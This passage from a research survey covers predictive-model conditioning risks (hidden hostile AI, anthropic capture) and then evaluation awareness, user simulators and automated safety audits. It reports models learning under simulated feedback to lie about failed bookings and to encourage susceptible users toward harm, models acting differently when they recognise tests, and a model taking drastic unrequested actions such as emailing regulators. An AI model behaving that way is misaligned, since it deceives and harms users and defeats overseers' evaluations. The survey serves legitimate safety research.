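Another proposal is to ask the model only about the past, before powerful AI was likely to exist. Developers could train a model on data up to some date and use it to forecast the years between then and now. The relevant prior is then the chance that a hostile AI existed at that date. If that chance was one in a million, a user who accepts a 1 per cent risk can make requests with probabilities as low as about 0.0001, compared with about 0.1 under the prior used above.

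This also avoids direct self-fulfilment, because an answer given today can't influence last decade's research. But the prediction must assume that the model didn't exist then, or it may still account for an influence the model doesn't have. The forecast avoids recursion only if it also ends before researchers began to rely on generative models, and the period of that reliance gets longer each year.

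Hubinger and colleagues' main reservation is that a model trained only on old text has less data to learn from and less knowledge of recent developments. Users also lose the five-year lead that made the original proposal attractive. They could still learn what researchers would have done with more money or different priorities, but only over a period that has already passed.

Developers might instead train on all the available data and prompt the model with a past that never happened. In one example, a model trained on data up to 2022 receives a prompt that describes a nuclear war in 2020, which contradicts its training data. The model might continue the alternative history as intended, or treat the prompt as fiction or as evidence that a hostile AI has falsified the record. If models could reliably produce alternative histories, users could ask for ones with long periods without AI. Hubinger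 and colleagues consider this very promising, but dangerous until people understand how the model interprets such prompts.

Even when a model is trained only on old data, its existence is evidence about later events, and details such as its size and design suggest what kind of world produced it. If the model takes its existence as given, every history it forecasts may include someone building it, perhaps earlier than anyone really did. The simulated researchers could then query it. Its answers might be self-fulfilling only in the simulated world, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about answers that would be self-fulfilling in many worlds, including the real one.

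### A commitment to ignore the model

In one proposal by Hubinger and colleagues, researchers commit in advance to ignoring the predictor if a quantum random number generator produces a particular result. They then ask the predictor to forecast a world in which that result occurred. This resembles a counterfactual oracle, except that the random event appears in the prompt rather than in the scoring.

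The predictor shouldn't treat the commitment as unusual if the real researchers have made the same one. A hostile AI can't control a true random number generator, so the result is equally likely with or without a hostile AI. The two probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability of a hostile AI stays at 0.001 however unlikely the result was.

But a prompt can contain only a report of the number, so an AI that can't control the generator may still be able to fake the report by hacking the software that displays the result or replacing the generator. If it would certainly do this, the original formula applies again. For a result with probability 0.0005, even a 1 per cent chance that it would fake the report raises the probability of a hostile AI from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

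A fair coin would be much safer. Even if a hostile AI would certainly fake the result, a request with probability 0.5 raises the probability of a hostile AI only to 0.2 per cent. But the researchers would have an even chance of having to ignore their model for five years. If they tossed a coin for each query instead, ten such results in a row would have a probability of about 0.001, and the probability of a hostile AI would return to 50 per cent.

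Lucassen raises a more ambitious version as an open question. A research group could commit to abandoning the model and following some costly plan if a billion-sided die came up 1. Users could then condition the model on that outcome, though the group would almost certainly never have to carry out the plan. Because a real 1 is so unlikely, the request would be safe only if the model assigned almost no probability to a faked roll.

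Ignoring one model doesn't remove the influence of others. Another predictor might work out the ignored answer and publish it, just as it could repeat a counterfactual oracle's erased forecast. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think users would probably have to ask for worlds with no powerful AI at all, which is less likely than the absence of one model.

### Simulated people who notice

The researchers inside the forecast can also treat the random number as evidence that they are in a forecast. They know that people planned to condition on this result, which is unlikely in real life but certain in a forecast that assumes it. If the result has a probability of 0.001 in real life, and they previously gave a probability of 0.001 to being in such a forecast, seeing it raises that probability to about 50 per cent. They might then abandon their research and write messages to whoever is reading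 the forecast.

Hubinger and colleagues don't think it is a problem in itself for simulated people to believe they are in a simulation. Some real people believe this about themselves, and an accurate forecast should include them. The belief causes trouble when simulated people have evidence that real people lack, such as inconsistencies in an imperfect simulation, and act on it to influence the world outside. A predictor might be able to stop its simulated people from noticing these inconsistencies, but this could make it harder to forecast their behavior accurately.

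The random number is a different case, because real researchers who saw the same result would have the same grounds for suspicion. An accurate forecast of that world would include their reaction, so it could be useless to someone who wanted five years of normal research.

An odd situation can have the same effect without any random number. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes its decisions by simulating an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might soon realize from the questions that somebody is running a company with his answers, and it is unclear how he would respond. Choosing situations that could plausibly occur would help. Users can do this when they write a prompt. But if they steer the model through further training, nobody writes the condition down, so they might create a suspicious situation by accident.

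### Counting simulated queries

The predictor faces a similar question about its own position. A real researcher sends it a query, and researchers in its forecasts may send the same query to simulated copies of it. Suppose that each query leads on average to b simulated queries of the same kind. One real query then leads to b queries at the first level, b² at the second, and so on. If b is below 1, the total is

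1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b),

so real queries make up a share 1 − b of the total. Half of all such queries are real if b is 0.5, and a tenth if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and only a shortage of computing power would keep the number of simulated queries finite.

This calculation is only an illustration. A five-year forecast of a whole field might contain thousands of queries, but a predictor that roughly estimated what models usually answer wouldn't work out any of them in detail. It is unclear whether a query that appears only as part of a summary should count. People also dispute whether a reasoner should treat itself as a random member of a group that includes simulated cases, and the answer depends on which queries belong to the group.

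Even if the count is right, it may not affect the forecast. If the simulated world is a faithful copy of the real one, researchers in both would go on to write much the same papers, so the same forecast would be correct in both. Which world the predictor is in matters when the two differ in what happens next.

It could also matter to a predictor that chooses answers for their effects. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a predictor may give early answers that make later ones easier. The worry applies even to a predictor that optimizes only its current answer. If it can't tell which query in a chain it is answering, it may favor a policy of giving such answers, because the current query may be one of the later ones.

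### Anthropic capture

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that a particular observer exists and sees what it sees. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "anthropic capture" for what happens when a predictor infers that its training data comes from a simulation and forecasts accordingly. Such a predictor might describe ordinary events up to the present and then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the world.

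A future hostile AI could try to influence the real predictor's output by running many simulations of the predictor. If there were 99 simulated copies for every real one, a predictor that counted them all equally would assign a 99 per cent probability to being simulated. Its output would then depend on what the simulator chose to make happen next in the simulated worlds. Unlike the hidden hostile AI, which has to work within the predicted world, the simulator can change anything from outside.

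An unlikely prompt can make the simulation hypothesis more probable, just as it can make a hidden hostile AI more probable, so both limit how unlikely a safe prompt can be. If the simulation hypothesis had a separate prior of 0.001 and could explain any observation, users would have to make their prompts about twice as likely to keep the combined risk the same. Asking about the past doesn't lower this prior, because a simulation can start at any date. A more careful prompt doesn't rule out the hypothesis either, because a simulation can contain anything a user might put in a prompt.

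Hubinger and colleagues' preferred remedy is a predictor that forecasts one specific physical data source, such as the text a particular company's software collects from the real internet. A simulated internet on another computer is a different source, so nothing that happens there would affect the forecast. By contrast, a predictor that accounts for every process that could have produced its data would include simulated sources.

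Both kinds of predictor could fit the training data equally well, so the training loss alone may not determine which one developers get. One hope is that a model won't use capacity to represent the simulation hypothesis, because that doesn't improve its predictions during training. But a model that learns a very general method of searching for explanations might find it anyway. A model could also consider the hypothesis and refuse to be influenced, as someone might refuse to give in to blackmail, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would require something more like an agent than a predictor. They conclude that developers would probably need tools to examine the model's internal workings.

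The remedy doesn't protect against a hidden hostile AI. Such an AI could publish text on the real internet, and a model that predicts the real internet would have to predict that text too. Developers could try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model would learn never to predict any. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a hostile AI could persuade humans to write what it wanted.

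### Whether a model would take these stories seriously

The reader who warned Jermyn about a world without simulations based the warning on the Solomonoff prior, an idealised rule that, like the standard version of Meulemans and colleagues' inductor, favours shorter programs. Some programs that fit the data might contain intelligent beings who try to influence anyone using the rule. In the discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn answered that a trained model's prior comes from an enormous amount of text about the world. He saw no reason for it to favour explanations with short descriptions over ones the text made likely.

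In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a predictor that prefers short descriptions should treat such stories as implausible. They are responding to a 2016 argument by Christiano, who considers it possible, but not likely, that the argument applies to real systems. In his version, intelligent beings in a simple universe broadcast data copied from important worlds that they could exploit. A predictor that treated the broadcasts as the source of its data would repeat any errors the beings inserted.

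Cohen and Hutter compare two explanations of a record of human behaviour:

- The record is a random sample from important, exploitable worlds.
- Intelligent beings exist, they choose to broadcast samples from important, exploitable worlds, and the record is one of their samples.

Both explanations must also specify which world the sample came from, and where in that world. The second must also describe the beings and their unusual project, so Cohen and Hutter consider it much more complex. Each extra bit of description halves an explanation's weight, so 20 extra bits would make it about a million times less likely. They add that if the second explanation were simpler, people should likewise believe that somebody is broadcasting their experiences to them.

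This objection is strong against the idea of beings who operate from outside the world, but weaker against the idea of a hidden hostile AI. A world that contains such an AI can follow the same physical laws as ours, and much of models' training text discusses how one might arise. Jermyn's reply has the same limitation, because the calculation with h and x works for a prior learned from data.

Developers might lower h by removing text that makes hostile AI seem likely from the training data. Lucassen mentions this option but expects it to make the model less capable. Tice and colleagues have since trained a model on data with most discussion of AI removed, but they measured which actions it selected as an assistant, not its predictions about the world.

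The reader who cited AlphaFold against the idea of simulated worlds added that a detailed simulation of two thousand years would take far too much computation, and that a rough one would soon diverge from anything likely to happen. The reader expected a very capable model to work more like a futurist, who compares hundreds of economic, historical and scientific models and knows the limits of each. If the prompt only primed the model's imagination, the reader saw no reason to think it safer than asking directly for the alignment textbook.

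A model can infer that a hostile AI exists without simulating a world, just as a futurist would look for an explanation after reading that every researcher had given up a powerful tool. But it must treat the prompt as evidence about real events. If it treats the prompt as the premise of a story, it doesn't need to infer what made the premise true, though its forecast of the research then loses most of its value. Hubinger and colleagues mention a milder possibility, in which the model assumes that other unspecified parts of the world also differ in ways that make the request less surprising.

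### Trading this risk for speed

Lucassen wrote in 2022 that the risk from manipulated forecasts was "currently very low" and worth increasing in exchange for faster progress. Lucassen reasoned that success requires avoiding several separate failures, such as running out of time before somebody builds a dangerous AI. When one risk is tiny and another is large, raising the tiny one to lower the large one by the same amount improves the overall chance of success.

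In Lucassen's example, the current research plan would solve alignment in 35 years on average, while advanced AI would arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If both estimates are normally distributed and independent, the chance of solving alignment first is about 8 per cent. Forecasts that saved five years would raise it to about 24 per cent, which would justify a risk of failure of up to 67 per cent. If alignment instead took 20 years on average, the same saving would raise the chance from 76 to 92 per cent and justify a risk of only about 17 per cent. Whether the forecasts are worth the risk therefore depends heavily on how likely alignment is to be solved first without them.

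Lucassen also compares carrying out a plan with asking for a forecast of a world in which it succeeded. If the plan has probability c of success and the predictor gives probability n to a world without a hostile AI, the forecast is the better choice when

c < 2 − 1/n.

With a prior of 0.001 for a hostile AI, n is 0.999, and the forecast is the better option for any plan with less than about a 99.9 per cent chance of success. If n falls below 0.5, the forecast is never the better option. The comparison assumes that a written solution from an ordinary world guarantees success, which favours the forecast.

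Lucassen calls the risk very low because nobody was running such forecasts. That would change once people adopted the plan, and it doesn't show how dangerous each forecast would be. Lucassen leaves open whether anyone could safely test a model's prior for a hostile AI. Lucassen also assumes that the predictor can't account for the possibility that outsiders are simulating its whole world, and that in its forecasts, people never read the output of its copies. These assumptions exclude anthropic capture and recursive use, so the estimate covers only the danger from a hidden hostile AI.

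## Inferred and simulated users in present-day systems

The argument about who queries a model assumes that the model infers things about its user. Current models do this with ordinary users, from evidence much less dramatic than a worldwide ban on AI. Researchers have measured how well models infer a writer's age or education and detect that a message comes from a test. Developers also use models to simulate users, such as customers or programmers, by writing the messages of the person another model has to help.

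### Guessing who wrote a text

In a common experiment, a model reads comments by one author and guesses the author's personal traits. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts instructions that Staab and colleagues wrote for this in 2024. In the adapted version, the model is told to act as an expert investigator, reason through the text and give its three best guesses. According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles with eight labelled traits, and found that models could infer personal information without having memorised the text. In *InferPriv* (2026), the model sees only one outgoing message and has up to three guesses at a private trait of the sender. A practical need such as transport doesn't count as a trait.

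Staab and colleagues kept their profiles private because the contents were sensitive. Other researchers built SynthPAI, a public substitute containing more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments written by language models playing invented people. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) used it to test whether a model's internal state reveals an author's age. A separate predictor received numbers the model had stored while reading the comments, but not the comments themselves. Across 300 authors, its guesses were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age.

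These authors were simulated, so the result shows how well one model's state preserves the age that another model was told to portray. A simulated 60-year-old may be easier to recognise than a real one.

### Representations of the user

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a user model as the inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. Researchers usually look for these inferences with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a user trait from the language model's internal activity.

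*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, used probes to infer four user traits from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The probes were right 91 to 98 per cent of the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this accuracy was available from the wording alone by training a classifier that counted words and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without using a language model.

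| Trait | Most common answer | Wording alone | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The word counter did about as well as the probes, so these conversations can't show whether Llama 2 has a model of the user or only registers the wording. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote the conversations by role-playing users with an assigned trait, and they apparently made the trait very easy to spot. The cues also depended partly on which model played the user. A word counter trained on GPT-3.5's conversations correctly identified the user's gender in only 76 per cent of Llama 2's.

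Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with artificial introductions in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. The earlier *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) had users introduce themselves in controlled ways, and its probes for demographic traits reached 100 per cent accuracy. Holmov and colleagues trained probes of this kind on three models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar introductions but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on such conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72. The natural-conversation scores measure how well the probes matched the model's own answers when it was asked about the user, not how often the model was right about real people.

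Holmov and colleagues also tested whether the representation affects behaviour. They compressed a model's internal state after a conversation into 128 numbers, then added those numbers to the activity of a second copy that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy answered multiple-choice questions about the user the same way as the first. Editing the numbers could then change the answers. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, such edits switched the inferred trait 78 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random edits of the same size.

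Editing only the model's inference about the user's intent, from adversarial towards benign, reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 62 per cent. Editing the user's inferred gender had little more effect than a random edit.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on who the model takes the user to be. But the model has to infer intent from what the user writes, and the directions for intent, trust, tolerance of errors and style of interaction were nearly identical. The edit may therefore have made the request itself look less harmful, without changing a separate judgement about the person.

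### Telling a test from ordinary use

Whether the user is a researcher is an especially important inference for researchers studying these models. "Evaluation awareness" is the usual name for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first reports to 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval test that someone might have inserted a sentence to check whether it was paying attention.

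Needham and colleagues later gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* scores each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

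Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI measured how often a model's output included an unprompted suspicion that it was being tested. In September 2025 they reported that the rate had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) described an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because such suspicions appeared in the model's output too often for the tests to be reliable.

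A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, with scores above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar internal distinction, although nobody had explicitly trained the models to make it. Garg's caution applies here too, because tests differ from ordinary requests in wording, and a probe might detect the wording even if the model has drawn no conclusion from it.

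Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share s of tests, and misbehaves at rate a when it recognises one and at rate b otherwise. The tests then measure

sa + (1 − s)b.

A hypothetical model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary conversations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent. Researchers can't correct this figure unless they know how often the model recognises a test and how often it misbehaves in the tests it recognises. A real model may also recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway.

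Bayes' rule may explain why tests of extreme behaviour are easy to recognise. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is a test, and that a user leaves the model alone with proof of a crime in one in ten tests but only one in 100,000 ordinary conversations. A model in this situation should then put the probability that it is being tested at about 91 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the hidden hostile AI, but a test is a much less exotic explanation for the unusual prompt.

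### Simulated customers

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation to test or train another model. τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tests, uses one. The simulator receives a customer's goal, such as returning an order, and writes the customer's messages. The model under test, called the agent, replies and can change records in a shop's or airline's database. Software then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state.

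*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of user on the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, differed from people in several ways.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
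| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all the necessary details at once. A real customer might write that she needs help with a return, while a simulator would add her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase. When the agent made a mistake, simulators were more likely to politely suggest another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

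Zhou and colleagues compare two rates by dividing twice the smaller rate by their sum and multiplying by 100, which gives GPT-4o's politeness a score of 48. They combine such scores with measures of task success and customer ratings into an index with a maximum of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The index compares group averages, so it may miss some of the simulators' uniformity. A group in which everyone is occasionally polite can have the same average as one with a few very polite customers and many blunt ones.

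The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues compare to playing on "easy mode".

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on 115 shopping tasks, the rate ranged from 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed only the simulator could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

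They also asked people in four countries to try 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across the difficulty levels, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success between the two groups was almost 19 points, although the smaller group had only 22 participants.

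Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. The agent had never succeeded at these tasks with a simulator, but it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. Some of that difference probably comes from how they chose the tasks. A task counted as hardest if the agent failed it in five simulated attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task would fail all five about a third of the time. Its success rate on new attempts would then tend to be higher even with the same simulator.

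Simulators that also grade the agent add another source of error. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's replies as more human-like than people did, by 55 per cent of the rating scale. The automatic check of the database also matched customers' opinions poorly. People considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it marked as successes.

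### The case for simulators

Simulators are still useful because they are fast and cheap enough for developers to repeat a test after every change to a product. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) cites a system that used simulated visitors to compare versions of a website, and describes the method as reproducible and scalable. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then repeating a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks with people. If simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones but raise every agent's score by about the same amount, the ranking of the agents may still be right.

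Simulation also protects real people. Researchers can publish SynthPAI's invented author profiles when they can't publish real ones, and they can simulate a user who is tempted to take drugs to study how a model responds, without involving a real person in that position.

More realistic simulators should reduce the gap, but it isn't yet clear how to build them. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they found and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They cite Naous and colleagues, who found that better assistants don't make better simulators, and Dou and colleagues, who got closer to people's ratings by giving simulators a profile of the user.

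Training on real users' messages seems more promising, since ordinary assistants are trained to write like assistants. But four models fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. One of them, UserLM-8B, reacted to the agent's errors more like people than GPT-4o did, but sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Most of the four were small models that had trouble following the task instructions, and none had been trained on the study's conversations. Zhou and colleagues think fine-tuning on a separate collection of human conversations is still worth trying.

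### Audits with a simulated user

Safety researchers use simulators to look for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to test, such as whether a model will deceive its user. An auditor model plans a scenario and plays the user over many turns. If the model being tested tries to use a tool, the auditor also invents the result. A judge model then scores the transcript.

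The first release included 111 such instructions and tests of 14 models, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so some of the published evidence about released products now comes from simulated users.

Targets can often tell that these users aren't real. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* by showing a copy of the target one audit and one real conversation and asking which was more realistic. The copy would pick a perfect imitation half the time. It picked ordinary Petri audits in 14 per cent of comparisons when the target was Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10 per cent when it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 per cent when it was Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 per cent when it was GPT-5.5.

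They then had a copy of the target criticise the auditor's messages before the auditor sent them. The auditor wrote four versions of each message and revised each version twice, and the copy picked the most realistic one. This raised the four rates to 23, 26, 7 and 6 per cent.

The models also behaved differently in the more realistic audits. In the original audits, the judge flagged GPT-5.5 mainly for drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about apparent wrongdoing. Those audits provoked such actions by showing it documented misconduct, bluntly ordering it to stand down, and leaving it nobody else to contact. The realistic audits never created that situation, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse than before because it went along with harmful steps when they were hidden in routine work, though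 it had refused them when the auditor stated them openly.

The realistic audits presented the models with different situations, so these changes don't show that the models had been hiding their behaviour from the original audits. Realism can also conflict with the purpose of a test. The revised audits matched their instructions less closely, as one would expect if the behaviour under study arises mainly in rare situations.

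Other methods use parts of real deployments. Dish, an addition to Petri, runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in a real product. The auditor then talks to the product as a human user would, according to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri. In a study published by Anthropic, auditors received real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In tests of whether models cheat on their tasks, this raised the average rate at which audits passed as real from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, without significantly changing how often models cheated. The extra material might change the results of other audits, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives.

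Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 public records of people working with Claude Code, a coding assistant, and cut each one at a natural break. An auditor then continued as the user for up to three exchanges. In comparisons with other real sessions, the continued audits were judged more realistic 42 per cent of the time, the original sessions 43 per cent, and audits invented from scratch 29 per cent. Only five of the 900 continued audits contained any suspicion, even an uncertain one, that the session was a test.

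The comparison somewhat overstates the auditor's performance, because the judge saw each whole transcript, including the real part. A few simulated messages at the end of a long human conversation may have little effect on the verdict. The scenario also affected the results more than the choice of target model did. On a ten-point scale for exceeding the user's instructions, each model's average differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its highest- and lowest-scoring scenarios, while models in the same scenario differed by at most 0.43.

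### When tester and target are the same model

Ahlqvist and colleagues normally used Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, even when it was also the target. When it was both auditor and target, the same model played the user, answered the user, criticised the user's messages, chose between them and judged whether the result looked real.

This makes sense if the aim is to produce a test that the target can't recognise, because success depends on the target's own judgement. It is a weaker guide to whether the simulated user resembles a person. If Sonnet 4.6 represents users as writing in complete, polite sentences, the auditor may write that way and the judge may rate the result as realistic. The error would then go undetected, because nothing in the process provides a different picture of how users write.

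The study by Zhou and colleagues contains a possible case. GPT-5.1, the evaluator, rated the agent as very human-like, but people who used the agent often found it robotic. The agent was GPT-5.2, from the same family as the evaluator. Other companies' models also generally gave ratings that were too high, so the shared family may not be the reason.

Lim and Neo found that continued audits of DeepSeek V4 Pro looked slightly less real than those of the other two targets. They suggest this may be because the auditor and judge were both DeepSeek models. But the same auditor worked on all three targets, so its relation to the judge alone wouldn't explain why only one target stood out. In one scenario, the gap between audit and source was more than twice its standard error. With nine combinations of target and scenario, at least one gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the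 time if the results were independent.

Using one model in several roles had its clearest effect with GPT-5.5. When copies of GPT-5.5 criticised the auditor's messages, the audits drifted from their instructions much faster than audits of other targets. Its critiques took the purpose of the test into account about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. In a small trial with ten audits per condition, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as critic brought the audits back to the subject, but replacing it as target or selector did not.

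Simulating users with a model from another family would remove some shared habits, though assistants from different companies have many of the same ones. Real users' messages are a better check.

### Training on simulated users

A simulator's mistakes matter more in training, because the agent adapts to them. Suppose an agent can either act at once or first ask for missing details. Acting at once succeeds only when the customer has already given all the details, which simulators do 90 per cent of the time and people 40 per cent. Asking first succeeds 80 per cent of the time with both. An agent trained on simulators would learn to act at once, so it would succeed with people 40 per cent of the time instead of 80. These figures are invented, but the direction of the error follows from the differences Zhou and colleagues measured.

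Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed what a model can learn when simulated users reward the wrong things. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. Training then made the approved replies more likely.

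In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by violence, theft or drugs. If all users approved of encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book travel with a tool that failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In a later experiment, only some of the therapy users were susceptible, and the others approved of sound advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the model the approval of most users, so its best strategy was to work out which kind of user was writing. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with the rest. The users' background descriptions at first suggested that they were either gullible or independent, but the effect persisted when the descriptions no longer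 called the susceptible users gullible.

General tests didn't reveal the problem. After training with 2 per cent susceptible users, the model's scores for flattery and toxic language were the same as before. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the reservation and instead learned to talk the user out of travelling.

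The simulator was also a copy of the original Llama model, except in one setting that used GPT-4o-mini. The trained model may therefore have learned which responses get positive feedback from Llama when it simulates a susceptible person. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't require the trained model and the simulator to come from the same family. They didn't test the effect on real users because that would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people give this kind of feedback.

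Later work supports part of the mechanism. Holmov and colleagues edited a model that nobody had trained to target susceptible users, and the edits changed its refusals. They also cite Zhong and colleagues, who found in 2026 that leading models adjust their behaviour to the user's inferred identity but rarely mention it. Neither result shows that models in commercial use have learned to exploit anyone.

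### Comparison with the older argument

The older argument concerned what a model might infer about the whole world from whether anyone was querying it. The measured inferences can rest on the same reasoning but are much narrower, because a model that recognises a test has learned something about one conversation. Simulated queries are also no longer hypothetical, since audits and training consist of them. A developer can count these queries directly instead of estimating how many a forecast contains.

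An audit in which Sonnet 4.6 plays a user of Sonnet 4.6 closely resembles recursive use, except that the target actually runs. The auditor receives a real reply to each message before writing the next, so it never has to predict its copy's output. To plan several turns ahead, it would have to forecast the replies, which it could do by predicting its own answers. None of these experiments tested whether it does this.

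None of them shows a model solving for a fixed point either. The critics in the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues search for a message that a copy of the target will accept as real, but a convincing message isn't a forecast that people's reactions could make true or false. Williams and colleagues trained their models until the simulated users' approval stopped rising. The models reached that point by trial and error, and the rules that determined approval did not change during training.
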